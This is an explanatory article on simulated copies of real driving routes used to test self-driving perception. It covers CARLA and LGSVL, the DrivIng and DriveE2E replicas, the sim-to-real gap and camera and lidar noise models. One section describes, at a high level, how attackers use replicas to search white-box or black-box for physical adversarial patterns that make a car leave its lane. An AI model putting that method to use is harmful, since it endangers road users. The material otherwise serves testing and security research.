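# Simulated Copies of Real Driving Routes for Testing and Attacking Autonomous-Vehicle Perception

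## What a simulated copy of a driving route is and what it is for

A replica is a computer model of one particular real road, with enough detail that driving software can steer a virtual car along it. Many engineers call it a digital twin. Developers of self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use replicas to find situations in which their software fails, before a real car encounters them. Attackers, so far mostly security researchers, use them to find roadside patterns and objects that make the software fail. Replicas usually run in a game engine such as Unreal Engine or Unity, a program made for video games that draws 3D scenes and computes physics in real time. It is hard to know whether a real car with a real camera would fail in the same way as the virtual one.

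### From sensor data to steering

A car with automated driving carries cameras and often a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels many times a second, and a lidar produces a point cloud, a list of the positions where its pulses hit something. Neither output labels pedestrians or lanes. The driving stack, the car's complete driving software, has to work out a steering angle from this data.

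Most stacks do this in steps. The perception system identifies objects, lanes and signs from pixels and points, usually with neural networks trained on labelled images. Localisation software works out the car's position, often by matching sensor readings against a high-definition (HD) map, which records traffic rules and the positions of lanes and signs to within centimetres. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this design modular in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. An end-to-end model instead replaces part or all of the chain with a neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving decisions or commands.

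In a modular stack, an early error carries into later stages. If perception places a lane line half a metre too far to the left, even a faultless planner will shift its path by the same amount. Attackers therefore tend to target perception, and a replica with badly drawn lane lines can cause the same error by accident.

### What a replica has to copy

A game engine stores the shapes and surfaces of a scene, computes how light falls on them, calculates forces and collisions, and moves characters, which in a driving simulator are cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A driving simulator can build on these functions but needs others. German Ros, a researcher on the open-source simulator CARLA, told Smyth (2020), in *Converging gaming and AV simulator technologies*, that Unreal Engine 4 gave the project camera rendering, large scenes and a connection to a physics engine. The CARLA team had to add traffic,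 sensors, the import of large maps and a programming interface. Researchers have also taken training images from a finished game, Grand Theft Auto V, but Rong, Shin and colleagues (2020) point out in *LGSVL Simulator* that such a game supports hardly any sensors besides a camera and gives no repeatable control over traffic.

On top of the engine, a replica needs copies of the place, the traffic and its trajectories, the sensors, and the vehicle's own motion.

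A simulated copy of a driving route places the road surface, markings, signs, kerbs and buildings in their real positions. Rong and colleagues, who built the LGSVL simulator on Unity at LG Electronics, made a copy of Borregas Avenue in Sunnyvale, California, from recorded images and point clouds. The 3D scene needs a matching HD map, because simulated cars use the map to keep their lanes and obey the traffic lights, and the driving stack under test may use it to localise and plan. If the map puts a stop line two metres from its position in the scene, the stack can fail for a reason that does not exist on the real road. LGSVL therefore imports and exports HD maps, so that the simulator and the stack can use the same one.

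How accurate the copy must be depends on its use. rFpro (2026), a British simulation company, sells a copy of Japan's 15 km Hakone Turnpike that it describes as accurate to one millimetre, and a carmaker uses it to develop vehicle dynamics. Millimetre differences in road height affect a car's suspension, but the wear and brightness of the lane paint matter more for a camera test.

Simulated traffic can be replayed from recordings or generated by models. A replayed car keeps to its recorded path, so it may drive into the car under test if that car brakes earlier than the original did. A car controlled by a traffic model reacts, but only as realistically as the model allows. Fifty of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed deal with the realism of traffic.

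The replica must reproduce each sensor's mounting position, viewing angle and frame rate. In LGSVL, the user lists these in a text file, along with details such as the number of laser beams in a lidar. A sensor model is a set of equations that computes what a particular camera or lidar would record of the scene, including lens distortion and noise. The vehicle's motion also affects the camera image. When a car brakes, its front dips, which tilts the camera down and moves the horizon up in the image. LGSVL has only a basic motion model, but users can connect a better one from another program.

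### One frame round the loop

In a simulator that runs at 20 frames a second, each frame covers a twentieth of a second of driving. At the start of a frame, the engine moves the other road users forward by that much time. It then draws the scene from the virtual camera's position and traces the lidar's beams until they hit a surface, and the sensor model adds sensor imperfections. A communication bridge sends the image and the point cloud to the driving stack in the message format that a real car uses. The stack returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and the vehicle model uses them to compute where the car is a twentieth of a second later. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car has moved about 75 centimetres, and the engine draws the next image from its new position.

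This is a closed-loop test, in which the software's decisions change what its sensors record next. Suppose the perception system misplaces a lane line and the car turns one degree off course. The car drifts sideways about 26 centimetres every second, and each new image shows the lane from a slightly worse position. The software may recover as the error becomes obvious, or the error may grow until the car leaves its lane.

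An open-loop test cannot show which of these happens, because it runs the software on recorded or rendered images from a fixed path, and the software's decisions don't affect the next image. Open-loop tests take few resources to run, can use real camera recordings, and suit questions such as whether a detector finds the pedestrian in an image. Testing whether the car stops in time requires a closed-loop test. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which different inputs caused failures in the two kinds of test.

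Simulators also let engineers test part of the driving stack on its own. Rong and colleagues describe a mode in which LGSVL bypasses perception and sends the planner the true position and size of every object. This mode is useful for debugging a planner, but passing a test in it is no evidence that camera-based perception works.

### From software-in-the-loop to the road

Engineers replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step.

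| Test | Driving software | Sensor data | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | real | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | real, on the car's own computer | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | simulated | real, on a track or test bench | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with simulated objects inserted | real | real, with some simulated road users |
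| Test track | real | real | real | real but staged |
| Public road | real | real | real | real |

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell from labels like these which parts of an experiment are real, so they record six components separately: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's actuation and the computer that runs the software.

The distinction matters most for cameras. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses real brakes, tyres and steering delays, but the images still come from a renderer, so it gives better evidence about stopping distance than about whether the camera would have detected the pedestrian. Mixed reality uses a real camera on a real road, but the object that usually decides the test is still computer-generated. According to Smyth, the carmaker Volvo and the Finnish headset maker Varjo had engineers drive a real car while wearing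 a headset that added a virtual pedestrian or animal to the road, which also appeared in the data from the car's sensors. This method puts nobody in danger and doesn't require an inflatable dummy.

### Why road miles alone are not enough

If public roads are the most realistic test, a company could drive its car on them until it has proved the car safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND Corporation, calculates how many miles that would take. The benchmark is the death rate for human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the report, gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate is low because, as RAND notes, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year.

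If a car has a fatal crash with probability *p* in each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a company must drive about that many miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than *p*. If *p* is the human rate, that is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take enough driving to produce roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, and the same cars would need 400 years.

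The argument can be challenged on both its fleet size and its statistics. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which a Bayesian method, which counts evidence from before the road test, cuts the 275 million miles to 69 million if the test has no deaths. Once deaths have occurred, the required distances are again impractically long.

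Larger fleets and better statistics do not solve two problems with road testing. First, the software changes. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture, treats the accumulated evidence as void after any edit to the code. Lambertenghi and colleagues say only that changes can require renewed evidence, which seems closer to the truth for a small fix. Second, road testing exposes the public to the failures that testers are looking for. A simulator can repeat a near-collision a thousand times overnight without hurting anyone, but simulated miles count as evidence only as far as the simulation resembles the road.

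### What developers and attackers look for

Developers usually vary the conditions in a replica (a lower sun, a faster cyclist, a wet road) until the software fails, replay the same run to locate the fault, and then run it again on the new version. The replay and the retest require the simulator to repeat a run exactly. Rong and colleagues advertise deterministic physics for that reason, although some simulators give different outcomes when the same test runs twice.

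An attacker first chooses a failure, such as a car leaving its lane at a certain bend, then searches for a physical adversarial pattern that causes it. Such a pattern is a printed, painted or placed object designed to make a perception system err. The attacker cannot edit the camera's images directly, so the pattern has to work on the road as the car approaches, from many distances and in changing light. A simulated copy of the route lets the attacker try thousands of candidate patterns without placing each one on the real road.

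The attacker may well know the route, since anyone can film a public road. CARLA (2025) announced a tool that generates an environment from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, so making a rough copy does not require a survey team. The attacker may also know the car model and can buy or rent one to measure where its camera sits. Apollo and Autoware, two widely used driving stacks, are open source, so an attacker can mount a white-box attack, which uses the model's internals to compute which small change to the pattern increases the error most. Most commercial software is closed, which leaves black-box attacks. The attacker can try a pattern, observe the car's reaction and adjust the pattern, or design it against a similar open model and hope that it also works on the car.

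Testers and attackers use much the same virtual roads. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for evaluating attacks in scenes that allow white-box calculations, includes CARLA's towns, ported to a newer version of Unreal Engine.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a result or observation in simulation and its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two errors it causes. The first is false confidence, when the simulation is easier than the real road and a system passes a test it would fail outside. The second is false alarms, failures that occur only in simulation and lead engineers to spend time on faults of the simulator. In attack testing, a pattern that fools only the virtual car is a false alarm. If a pattern looks harmless in the replica but works on the street, the result is false confidence, and a company that screens for attacks only in simulation would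 miss it.

Measuring a simulator's errors requires running the same tests in simulation and in reality. The rate of false confidence is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, and the rate of false alarms is the share of simulated failures that pass in reality. A stricter pass mark lowers the first and usually raises the second, so a single figure for "agreement" can hide a dangerously high rate of false confidence.

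Visible differences do not reliably predict either rate. A simulated image can differ from a real one in its colours, lane markings or car shapes without changing what the stack does. Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that a better image can leave behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the verdict when a car brakes at the last moment. Researchers therefore have to show both that a difference changes the software's behaviour and that the changed behaviour alters the verdict. There is little published evidence on these links. Of the 235 studies, 179 try to reduce the gap, but only 61 measure it in more than one of four ways (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and those 61 do not necessarily trace how a difference in one affects the next.

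### The main simulators and their present state

Several well-known simulators are no longer in development. LG stopped work on LGSVL, by then called SVL Simulator, on 1 January 2022. AirSim, which Microsoft Research released in 2017 for drones and ground vehicles, gets no further updates, according to Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform* page, but IAMAI Consulting's *Project AirSim* continues it as open source. AWSIM, a Unity simulator that TIER IV made for Autoware, is still in development and moved to the Autoware Foundation in May 2026. BeamNG.tech, whose strength is a physics engine that computes how a vehicle's body deforms, is also still in development, and BeamNG released version 0.40 on 23 November 2026. rFpro remains a commercial product. Researchers use CARLA most, in 45 of the 235 studies. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) moved the simulator to Unreal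 Engine 5.5, but some functions and assets exist only in the older branch on Unreal Engine 4.26, and the developers keep both. CARLA's *Downloads* page lists 0.9.16, a September 2025 release on the older engine, as the latest version. That version added neural reconstruction, which learns a 3D scene from recorded sensor data and draws new camera views from it. *Language2Drive*, a test of driving models from October 2026, still uses 0.9.16.

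## An 18 km real route rebuilt in CARLA

Most public driving datasets consist of many short clips from different places, and few come with a simulated copy of the roads. For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded one route of about 18 km from end to end and rebuilt all of it in CARLA. The route includes city streets, suburban roads, highway and several construction zones. Users of the dataset can render a moment from the real drive in the replica and compare the two images.

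### The recording car and its labels

The team, from Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt and the Technical University of Munich, used an Audi Q8 e-tron. Six colour cameras cover the full circle around the car, four with a horizontal view of 60° and two with 100°. A lidar on the roof sweeps 128 laser beams through a full turn 20 times a second, with a range of up to 240 m. A navigation unit combines satellite positioning with motion sensors to give the car's position 100 times a second, to within a centimetre.

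The car drove the route by day, at dusk and at night, and each drive took between 33 and 39 minutes. Annotators labeled the lidar point clouds at ten frames per second, drawing a 3D box around every road user and around objects such as cones and barriers. Each box has a position, a heading, one of 12 classes and a track number that stays with the same object from frame to frame. The drives produced about 63,000 frames and 1.2 million boxes. The simulation needs only these boxes, their timestamps and the car's own recorded positions to restage the traffic.

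### Placing 31,000 objects by hand

A georeferenced HD map ties the replica to global coordinates, so a satellite position that the Audi recorded corresponds to the same spot in CARLA. Rößle and colleagues built the 3D scene from separate recordings of the route, then added more than 1,200 handmade buildings, over 10,000 traffic signs and over 20,000 other objects. The replica covers 6 by 4 km.

That is about 1,300 objects per square kilometre. *UrbanIng-V2X* (Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) released a dataset along with the same university's earlier replica of three intersections, which has about 1,000 objects on 0.64 square kilometres. The newer replica is far larger but no denser.

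Other teams try to save some of this labour. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, builds its maps from aerial images, elevation data and OpenStreetMap, then corrects them with surveyed point clouds. *Low Fidelity Digital Twin for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes generating digital twins automatically, which is faster but gives less detail. Teams can also take surfaces from laser scans or learn the scene from camera images, as in *Cam2Sim* (2026).

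Georeferencing puts objects in the right positions but doesn't make them look right. A handmade building can stand in the right place with the wrong windows, and a lane line can follow the right curve in paint that is too clean. As evidence for the positions, Rößle and colleagues show matched views of the road and the replica, but they report no measured distance between a real kerb and its copy.

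### Kinematic replay

The simplest way to put the recorded traffic back on the virtual road is to copy it frame by frame. Rößle and colleagues call this kinematic replay. CARLA's clock advances in steps of 100 milliseconds, to match the ten labelled frames per second, and each step goes as follows:

1. The program removes every road user from the scene.
2. It places the ego vehicle, the car whose software is under test, at the position that the navigation unit recorded for that frame.
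3. For each labelled road user, it picks the CARLA model of the same class with the closest dimensions. It puts this model at the centre of the recorded box, with the recorded heading.
4. The virtual cameras and lidar record the scene.
5. The clock moves on by 100 milliseconds.

In this mode, a car disappears and a new one appears at its next position, 100 milliseconds later in the drive. CARLA's physics engine is not involved, so small errors cannot build up. Rößle and colleagues therefore attribute any remaining position error to the limited precision with which CARLA sets coordinates.

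Placing a simulated car at its label can still leave errors, because the label can be wrong and the model may not fit it. For example, if the closest model is 30 cm longer than the real car and the two share a centre, the model's rear bumper is 15 cm too close to a car following behind. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives in a replica of two South Korean districts. They line up the corners nearest to the lidar instead, because the lidar measured that part of the car and the annotators had to infer the rest of the box.

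Kinematic replay suits perception tests because a detector can process the real and rendered images of the same instant, with the same road users in nearly the same places. If it finds a cyclist in only one of the images, the cause lies in the rendering, the substitute model or a small placement error. An engineer can also rerun the same 38 minutes of daytime traffic with only the weather or the height of the sun changed. The published steps set each vehicle's position and heading but do not mention its headlights, brake lights or indicators. This gap matters at night, when lights are often the first parts of a vehicle visible to a camera.

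For planning tests the mode is of little use, because it allows only open-loop tests.

### Interactive re-simulation

In the second mode, the program sets up the scene from the first frame of the recording, then hands each road user to CARLA's autopilot and gives it that road user's recorded trajectory to follow. The autopilot keeps roughly to this path but reacts to nearby traffic, for example by yielding when another car changes lanes. The software under test drives the ego vehicle in a closed loop, and CARLA's physics engine is back in use.

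This suits planning tests. If the planner merges into a gap that is too small, the car behind brakes or hits it, and the planner has to deal with the result. However, the simulated traffic soon diverges from the recorded traffic, so after a few seconds there is no real image of the situation to compare with the rendered one. The published steps also add no new road users after the first frame, so a test of one merge works best if the run starts shortly before it.

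The length of the time step matters here, unlike in kinematic replay. *Configuring the simulation*, a page in the documentation for an older version of CARLA, advises never running below 10 frames a second, because the physics engine then falls out of sync with the rest of the simulation. A step of 100 milliseconds is exactly 10 frames a second, so it leaves no margin.

### What a clock error does to the copy

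A car at 72 km/h covers 20 metres a second, or 2 m between frames of the replay. If the clock that timestamps the Audi's positions is 50 milliseconds out from the one that timestamps its lidar data, the replay puts the car 1 m too far forward or back at that speed.

The lidar measured the labelled boxes relative to the car, so they move with it. The distance to the truck ahead stays correct, but the whole group of vehicles sits 1 m away from its proper place relative to the stop lines, signs and lane markings. A test of whether a detector finds the truck would still be valid despite this error, but a test of whether the car stops before the line would not.

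If the error is in the camera clock, the real image no longer matches the boxes. A parked car appears 1 m off, an oncoming car also doing 72 km/h appears 2 m off, and a car ahead at the same speed appears in the right place. In the 60° cameras, whose images are 1,920 pixels wide, a 1 m sideways error at a distance of 20 m is about 83 pixels.

An error of this size can change a detector's score. Rößle and colleagues measure detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that missed objects and false detections lower. They follow the rules of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the label's centre, and the results are averaged over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. If the labels were 1 m off, even a perfect detector would fail at 0.5 m. The navigation unit's one-centimetre accuracy is also of little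 use without accurate clocks, because a car at 72 km/h travels a centimetre in half a millisecond.

For timing and calibration, the DrivIng team followed the procedure that Sekaran and colleagues describe. Satellite signals synchronize the sensors' clocks. One turn of the lidar lasts 50 milliseconds, and each camera fires as the laser beams sweep through its field of view. Software then corrects every lidar point for the car's own movement during the turn, but it cannot correct for other road users, whose movements are unknown. With several vehicles and roadside sensors recording together, Sekaran and colleagues estimate a worst-case error of 0.7 m for an object moving at 50 km/h, the distance it travels in about 50 milliseconds.

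CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains that with a fixed time step, the physics and sensor data belong to one moment, so a rendered frame is not spread over time as a real one is. A real frame and its rendered copy therefore differ slightly in timing even when every clock is correct.

Timing gets harder still when the real car and its simulated copy run at the same time. In *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), three real cars drove through a double T-intersection on a test track while CARLA showed the same scene. The team could not synchronize the two frame by frame. It computed its perception scores inside the simulation and left the comparison with reality for later work.

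### Fifteen intersections in Beijing

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) copied 15 intersections in a Beijing test zone for automated driving, rather than a route. They imported HD maps into RoadRunner, a road-building program, and corrected them against satellite and street-level photographs. They took buildings from OpenStreetMap, added traffic lights by hand, and aligned everything in the 3D modelling program Blender.

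The traffic comes from cameras on poles, which capture much that a car's own sensors miss. The team chose 800 scenes from 100 hours of video. DrivIng relied on human annotators, but here detection and tracking software extracted the trajectories, so its mistakes can end up in the simulated traffic. The team discarded scenes with incomplete or implausible tracks.

The high viewpoint captures road users that DrivIng must miss, since a lidar on one car cannot record a cyclist hidden behind a bus. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by deleting every road user that the ego vehicle's cameras could not see and rerunning their driving models. Three of the four models scored slightly higher in the emptier scenes. An end-to-end model called VAD gained the most, rising from 62.3 to 65.9 on a driving score out of 100, while the fourth model lost about two points. The differences are small,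 but they suggest that a replica filled from one car's recordings is a slightly easier test than the real street.

DriveE2E's replay falls between DrivIng's two modes. The model under test steers the ego vehicle, and everyone else follows the recording without reacting. Yu and colleagues chose non-reactive traffic because reactive traffic models can behave erratically at dense intersections and would slow down large tests, but they list it as a limitation. In one of their examples, VAD accelerated too slowly while driving straight across an intersection, and a car hit it from behind. That car was following its recording and could not brake. A human driver probably would have braked, so the collision might not have happened in real traffic.

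The ranking of the models still depends on whether they steer the car. In the open-loop test, VAD's planned path was on average 0.89 m from the recorded one, compared with 1.08 m for UniAD, another end-to-end model. In the closed-loop test, UniAD completed 47% of the scenes without a collision or traffic violation, compared with 35% for VAD.

### What "91% similar" measures

Yu and colleagues also rate how similar their replicas are to the real objects, giving lanes 91%, road marks 90%, crosswalks 86%, plants 80% and surrounding buildings 50%. Vehicles score 92%, pedestrians 89% and cyclists 88%. The percentages for roads and surroundings come from a comparison with satellite images, and those for road users cover size and appearance. Yu and colleagues publish no formula for either set of percentages.

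Without a definition of the measure, a figure such as 91% for lanes could mean that 9 lanes in 100 are missing, or that the simulated and real lanes overlap by 91%, usually measured as shared area divided by combined area. For a lane 3.5 m wide, a sideways shift of about 16 cm gives a 91% overlap, but the same shift gives zero overlap for a painted line 15 cm wide. A lane-keeping system steers by the lines, so the useful figure would be the sideways error of the paint in centimetres.

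Satellite images also have the wrong viewpoint, because they show roofs and road surfaces from above, while a car's camera captures façades, the faces of signs and worn paint at a shallow angle. The 50% score for buildings may matter very little to a system that follows lane lines, but a good deal to one that localises itself by its surroundings. The 92% vehicle similarity does not measure whether a detector would find the vehicle.

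### A racetrack in Unity

A racetrack avoids much of the difficulty with traffic. In *Development of a High-Fidelity Simulation of Silesia Ring with ROS 2 Integration*, Krecht (2026) rebuilt a Polish circuit in Unity and AWSIM. The circuit hosted a competition for self-driving student cars in June 2025, in which eight teams competed (Shell Eco-marathon, 2025). Krecht's virtual car copies a real competition vehicle and its lidar, stereo camera, satellite receiver and motion sensors. It exchanges data with the driving software in the same formats as the real sensors, using ROS 2, a message system common in robotics.

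Krecht reports validating the model with data from tests of the real vehicle and concludes that it is useful for developing algorithms. Neither DrivIng nor DriveE2E made this check, since neither team drove a real car under the software it was testing. How much the check supports depends on what Krecht compared. Matching speeds and paths would be evidence for the vehicle model and the shape of the track, but validating the simulation for a camera-based system would require the software to make the same detections from real and simulated images.

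A simulation can closely match a real car's driving even when the sensor detections differ. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran one left turn both on a proving ground and in CARLA. DLR's *Empirical Simulation Validation* (2023) reports that the detections differed between the two, but the automated car followed nearly the same path and made the same decisions.

### Whether a detector was ever tested on the copy

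Rößle and colleagues name one remaining limitation of both replay modes, which is that CARLA has few vehicle models. Their recordings contain 8,502 car tracks, and each car is represented by the model closest to it in shape. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) describes how to turn photographs of one real car into a CARLA vehicle of the same shape and size. This is practical for a single test car but hardly for the thousands of cars in the recordings.

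DrivIng provides everything needed to compare real and simulated images, but it does not make that comparison. It tests its two detectors, the camera-based PETR and the lidar-based CenterPoint, on real recordings, not on the replica. PETR reached an mAP of 35.9 by day and 22.4 at night, and CenterPoint reached 79.3 and 66.1.

Yu and colleagues tested a camera-based detector, BEVFormer, but we can learn little about their intersections from the test. After training on images from the replicas, BEVFormer scored 0.632 on other images from the replicas and 0.129 on nuScenes. The same detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 there. However, nuScenes was recorded on other roads in other cities with different cameras, so the drop combines the effect of simulation with the effect of moving to a new place. Yu and colleagues note that detectors also lose accuracy between two real datasets.

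Lim and colleagues ran the missing test on their Korean replica, which uses the commercial simulator MORAI. They trained three camera-based detectors on real images from the two districts, then ran them on unseen real images and on rendered copies of those images. They scored both sets of detections against the real labels.

| Detector | mAP on real images | mAP on rendered copy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
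| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 47.5% |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 57.6% |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 51.4% |

The detectors lost about half their score on a replica of the streets where they had trained. Part of the loss is geometric. The corners of the simulated vehicles' boxes were on average 0.565 m from the real ones, partly because MORAI also has a limited selection of vehicles, so even a detector that found every simulated car would lose points at the strictest distance threshold. Another part comes from appearance. When Lim and colleagues used an image generator to make the rendered frames look like photographs, the detectors kept between 59% and 69% of their score.

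The loss was greater in the other direction. FCOS3D trained only on the unretouched rendered images had an mAP of 6.9 on real images, compared with 37.6 when trained on real images of the same scenes.

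## How CARLA and VisionSIM imitate the noise of real sensors

In the Korean replica, detectors scored only about half as high on rendered copies of real images as on the originals. Wrong shapes and surfaces explain part of that loss, but some could remain even with a flawless scene, because real cameras blur moving objects, measure dim light imprecisely and discard detail when they compress the file. A game engine starts from a clean image, so a sensor model has to add these errors.

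### From light to an image file

Light first passes through the lens, which bends straight lines near the edges of the image, darkens its corners and spreads light from bright sources such as headlights over neighbouring pixels.

Light then falls on the sensor for the exposure time, and anything that moves across the image during that time leaves a streak, called motion blur. According to a comment in CARLA's camera source code (*SceneCaptureSensor.cpp*), the exposure time of a driving camera is about 0.1 milliseconds by day and at most about 20 milliseconds at night. During a 20-millisecond exposure, a cyclist crossing 20 m ahead at 5 metres per second moves 10 cm, which leaves a streak about 8 pixels long in a 60° camera with 1,920 pixels across, like those that recorded DrivIng. By day, the streak is about 0.04 pixels long.

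During the exposure, photons (particles of light) release electrons in each pixel, and the camera measures how many have collected. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures give different counts. This variation is photon noise, or shot noise. Heat releases a few extra electrons even in darkness (dark current), and the electronics add read noise when they measure the charge. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) write most of this chain as a formula in *VisionSIM*, a paper on a sensor simulator of the same name. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), on a camera simulator for robotics, has a term for dark current. Combined, the two give roughly this value *y* for a pixel before colour processing:

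*y* = round(*K* · (min(*P*, *F*) + *r*))

- *P* is the number of electrons that collect in the pixel. It follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random arrivals, with mean *S* + *D* · *t*.
- *S* is the average number of electrons that the light releases during the exposure.
- *D* is the dark current in electrons per second, and *t* is the exposure time in seconds.
- *F* is the full-well capacity, the largest number of electrons a pixel can hold. Brighter light than that gives plain white.
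- *r* is the read noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of σ electrons.
- *K* is the gain, the number of brightness levels per electron.

The rounding to a whole level is quantisation.

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the signal-to-noise ratio without dark current is *S* / √(*S* + σ²). With a read noise of 5 electrons, the ratio is 100 / √125, or about 9, for a pixel with a mean of 100 electrons. It is about 100 for a mean of 10,000 electrons and 1.7 for a mean of 10.

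Night driving is near the lower end of this range. Full sunlight is about 10,000 times brighter than street lighting, and lengthening the exposure from 0.1 to 20 milliseconds makes up for only a factor of 200, so the pixel still collects about fifty times fewer electrons at night. Raising the gain brightens the picture but multiplies signal and noise alike, and a longer exposure would lengthen the streaks.

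If lane paint gives 10,000 electrons per pixel by day and the asphalt beside it gives 5,000, the difference is about 41 times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the paint gives 100 electrons and the asphalt 50, and the difference is 3.5 times the noise. If worn paint gives only 70 electrons in that light, a pixel of paint comes out darker than a pixel of asphalt about one time in sixteen. A neural network can make up for much of this noise by combining pixels, since averaging 25 of them cuts the noise to a fifth. That helps more with a long lane line than with a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels.

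Quantisation also matters most in the dark. If a pixel holds at most 20,000 electrons and the camera records 4,096 levels (12 bits), each level covers about 5 electrons, and the rounding error is small next to the read noise. With 256 evenly spaced levels (8 bits), each would cover about 78 electrons, and the 100-electron pixel would end up at level 1. Cameras therefore apply a tone curve before saving an 8-bit image, which gives dark areas more of the levels.

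Colour processing changes the noise again. Each pixel of a typical colour sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. It then usually suppresses noise, applies the tone curve and compresses the image. These steps turn independent errors in single pixels into blotches, and noise suppression can also erase faint texture. A simulator that adds noise to the finished image gets a different pattern from one that adds it before these steps.

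### What CARLA adds by default

CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists the settings of every sensor in the simulator.

| Sensor | Active by default | Available, but set to zero | No setting listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | dark corners, grain, glow, lens flare, automatic exposure, blur from depth of field | colour fringes | read noise, full-well capacity, compression |
| Lidar | random loss of points, extra loss of weak returns | noise in distance | errors in beam angle, reflectivity of surfaces |
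| GNSS (satellite positioning) | nothing | random noise, constant offset | drift, signals reflected off buildings |
| Inertial sensor | nothing | random noise, constant gyroscope offset | drift, constant accelerometer offset |

CARLA's camera effects come from Unreal Engine, whose makers designed them for games. The user can set the aperture, shutter speed and sensitivity, but the standard colour camera has no setting for the number of electrons or the strength of the grain. Grain in game engines generally imitates photographic film. Unity's *PostProcessing Grain*, a manual page for the engine behind LGSVL and AWSIM, describes a pattern that changes smoothly from pixel to pixel, with a slider for its strength in dark areas, whereas photon noise is independent in each pixel and the amount of light determines its strength.

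CARLA's newer branch, which its documentation now offers as version 1.0 on Unreal Engine 5.8, treats motion blur more realistically. The branch's source code converts the brightness at which automatic exposure settled into an exposure time for an f/2 lens, limited to between 0.05 and 20 milliseconds, and this time sets the length of the blur. At 20 frames a second, a 20-millisecond exposure smears a moving object over 40% of the distance it covers between frames. With this function switched off, CARLA disables motion blur in images smaller than 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, as it did before. That includes images at the default size of 800 × 600 given in the *Sensors reference*. The calculation does not change the grain, so a darker scene gets longer streaks without the extra noise a real camera would show.

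A new virtual camera can also take several seconds to adapt its exposure. In the newer code, the exposure settles by the second image. In versions without this correction, testers should discard the first seconds of a run.

CARLA's default lidar has 32 lasers and a range of 10 m, so anyone simulating a real device has to change the settings. CARLA deletes 45% of the points at random, then deletes some of the weak returns. It computes the relative intensity of a return as e^(−*a* · *d*), where *d* is the distance in metres and *a* is 0.004 per metre. Intensity falls to 0.8 at about 56 m, and below that value the chance of losing a point in the second step rises steadily towards 40% at zero intensity. At 100 m, the intensity is 0.67 and the chance is about 6%. Within the default range of 10 m, the second step deletes no points.

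CARLA's formula for lidar intensity has no term for the surface, so white lane paint and the asphalt next to it give the same intensity at the same distance. The simulated sensor therefore can't be used to test software that finds lane markings by their lidar intensity. Real lidars also tend to lose returns from dark or wet surfaces, while CARLA removes most of its lost points regardless of what they hit. If the user turns on distance noise, each point moves forward or back along its beam, but the beam's angle has no error. CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020) already described this model.

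The simulated satellite receiver and inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, are error-free until the user changes the settings. Localisation software tested with the defaults therefore gets exact positions. A real gyroscope with an uncorrected offset of 0.1 degrees per second would make the car's estimated heading wrong by 6 degrees after a minute.

Constant and random errors need to be simulated separately. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026), a study of maps built from many cars' detections, simulates a measured distance as the true distance plus a constant error and a random error. It draws the constant error once per sensor, to represent faulty mounting or calibration, and a new random error for each traffic sign the sensor detects. If both have a standard deviation of 10 cm, averaging 100 measurements from one sensor reduces the random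 part to 1 cm and leaves the constant part at 10 cm. In CARLA, a tester can imitate a fleet by drawing a new constant error for each simulated car. The noise seed fixes the sequence of random errors and defaults to 0, so the tester also needs to change it between runs.

### VisionSIM's sensor models

VisionSIM first uses Blender to render clean frames, along with exact distances and surface directions. A second program then computes what a particular sensor would have recorded, so a tester can change the exposure time or the read noise and rerun only that program.

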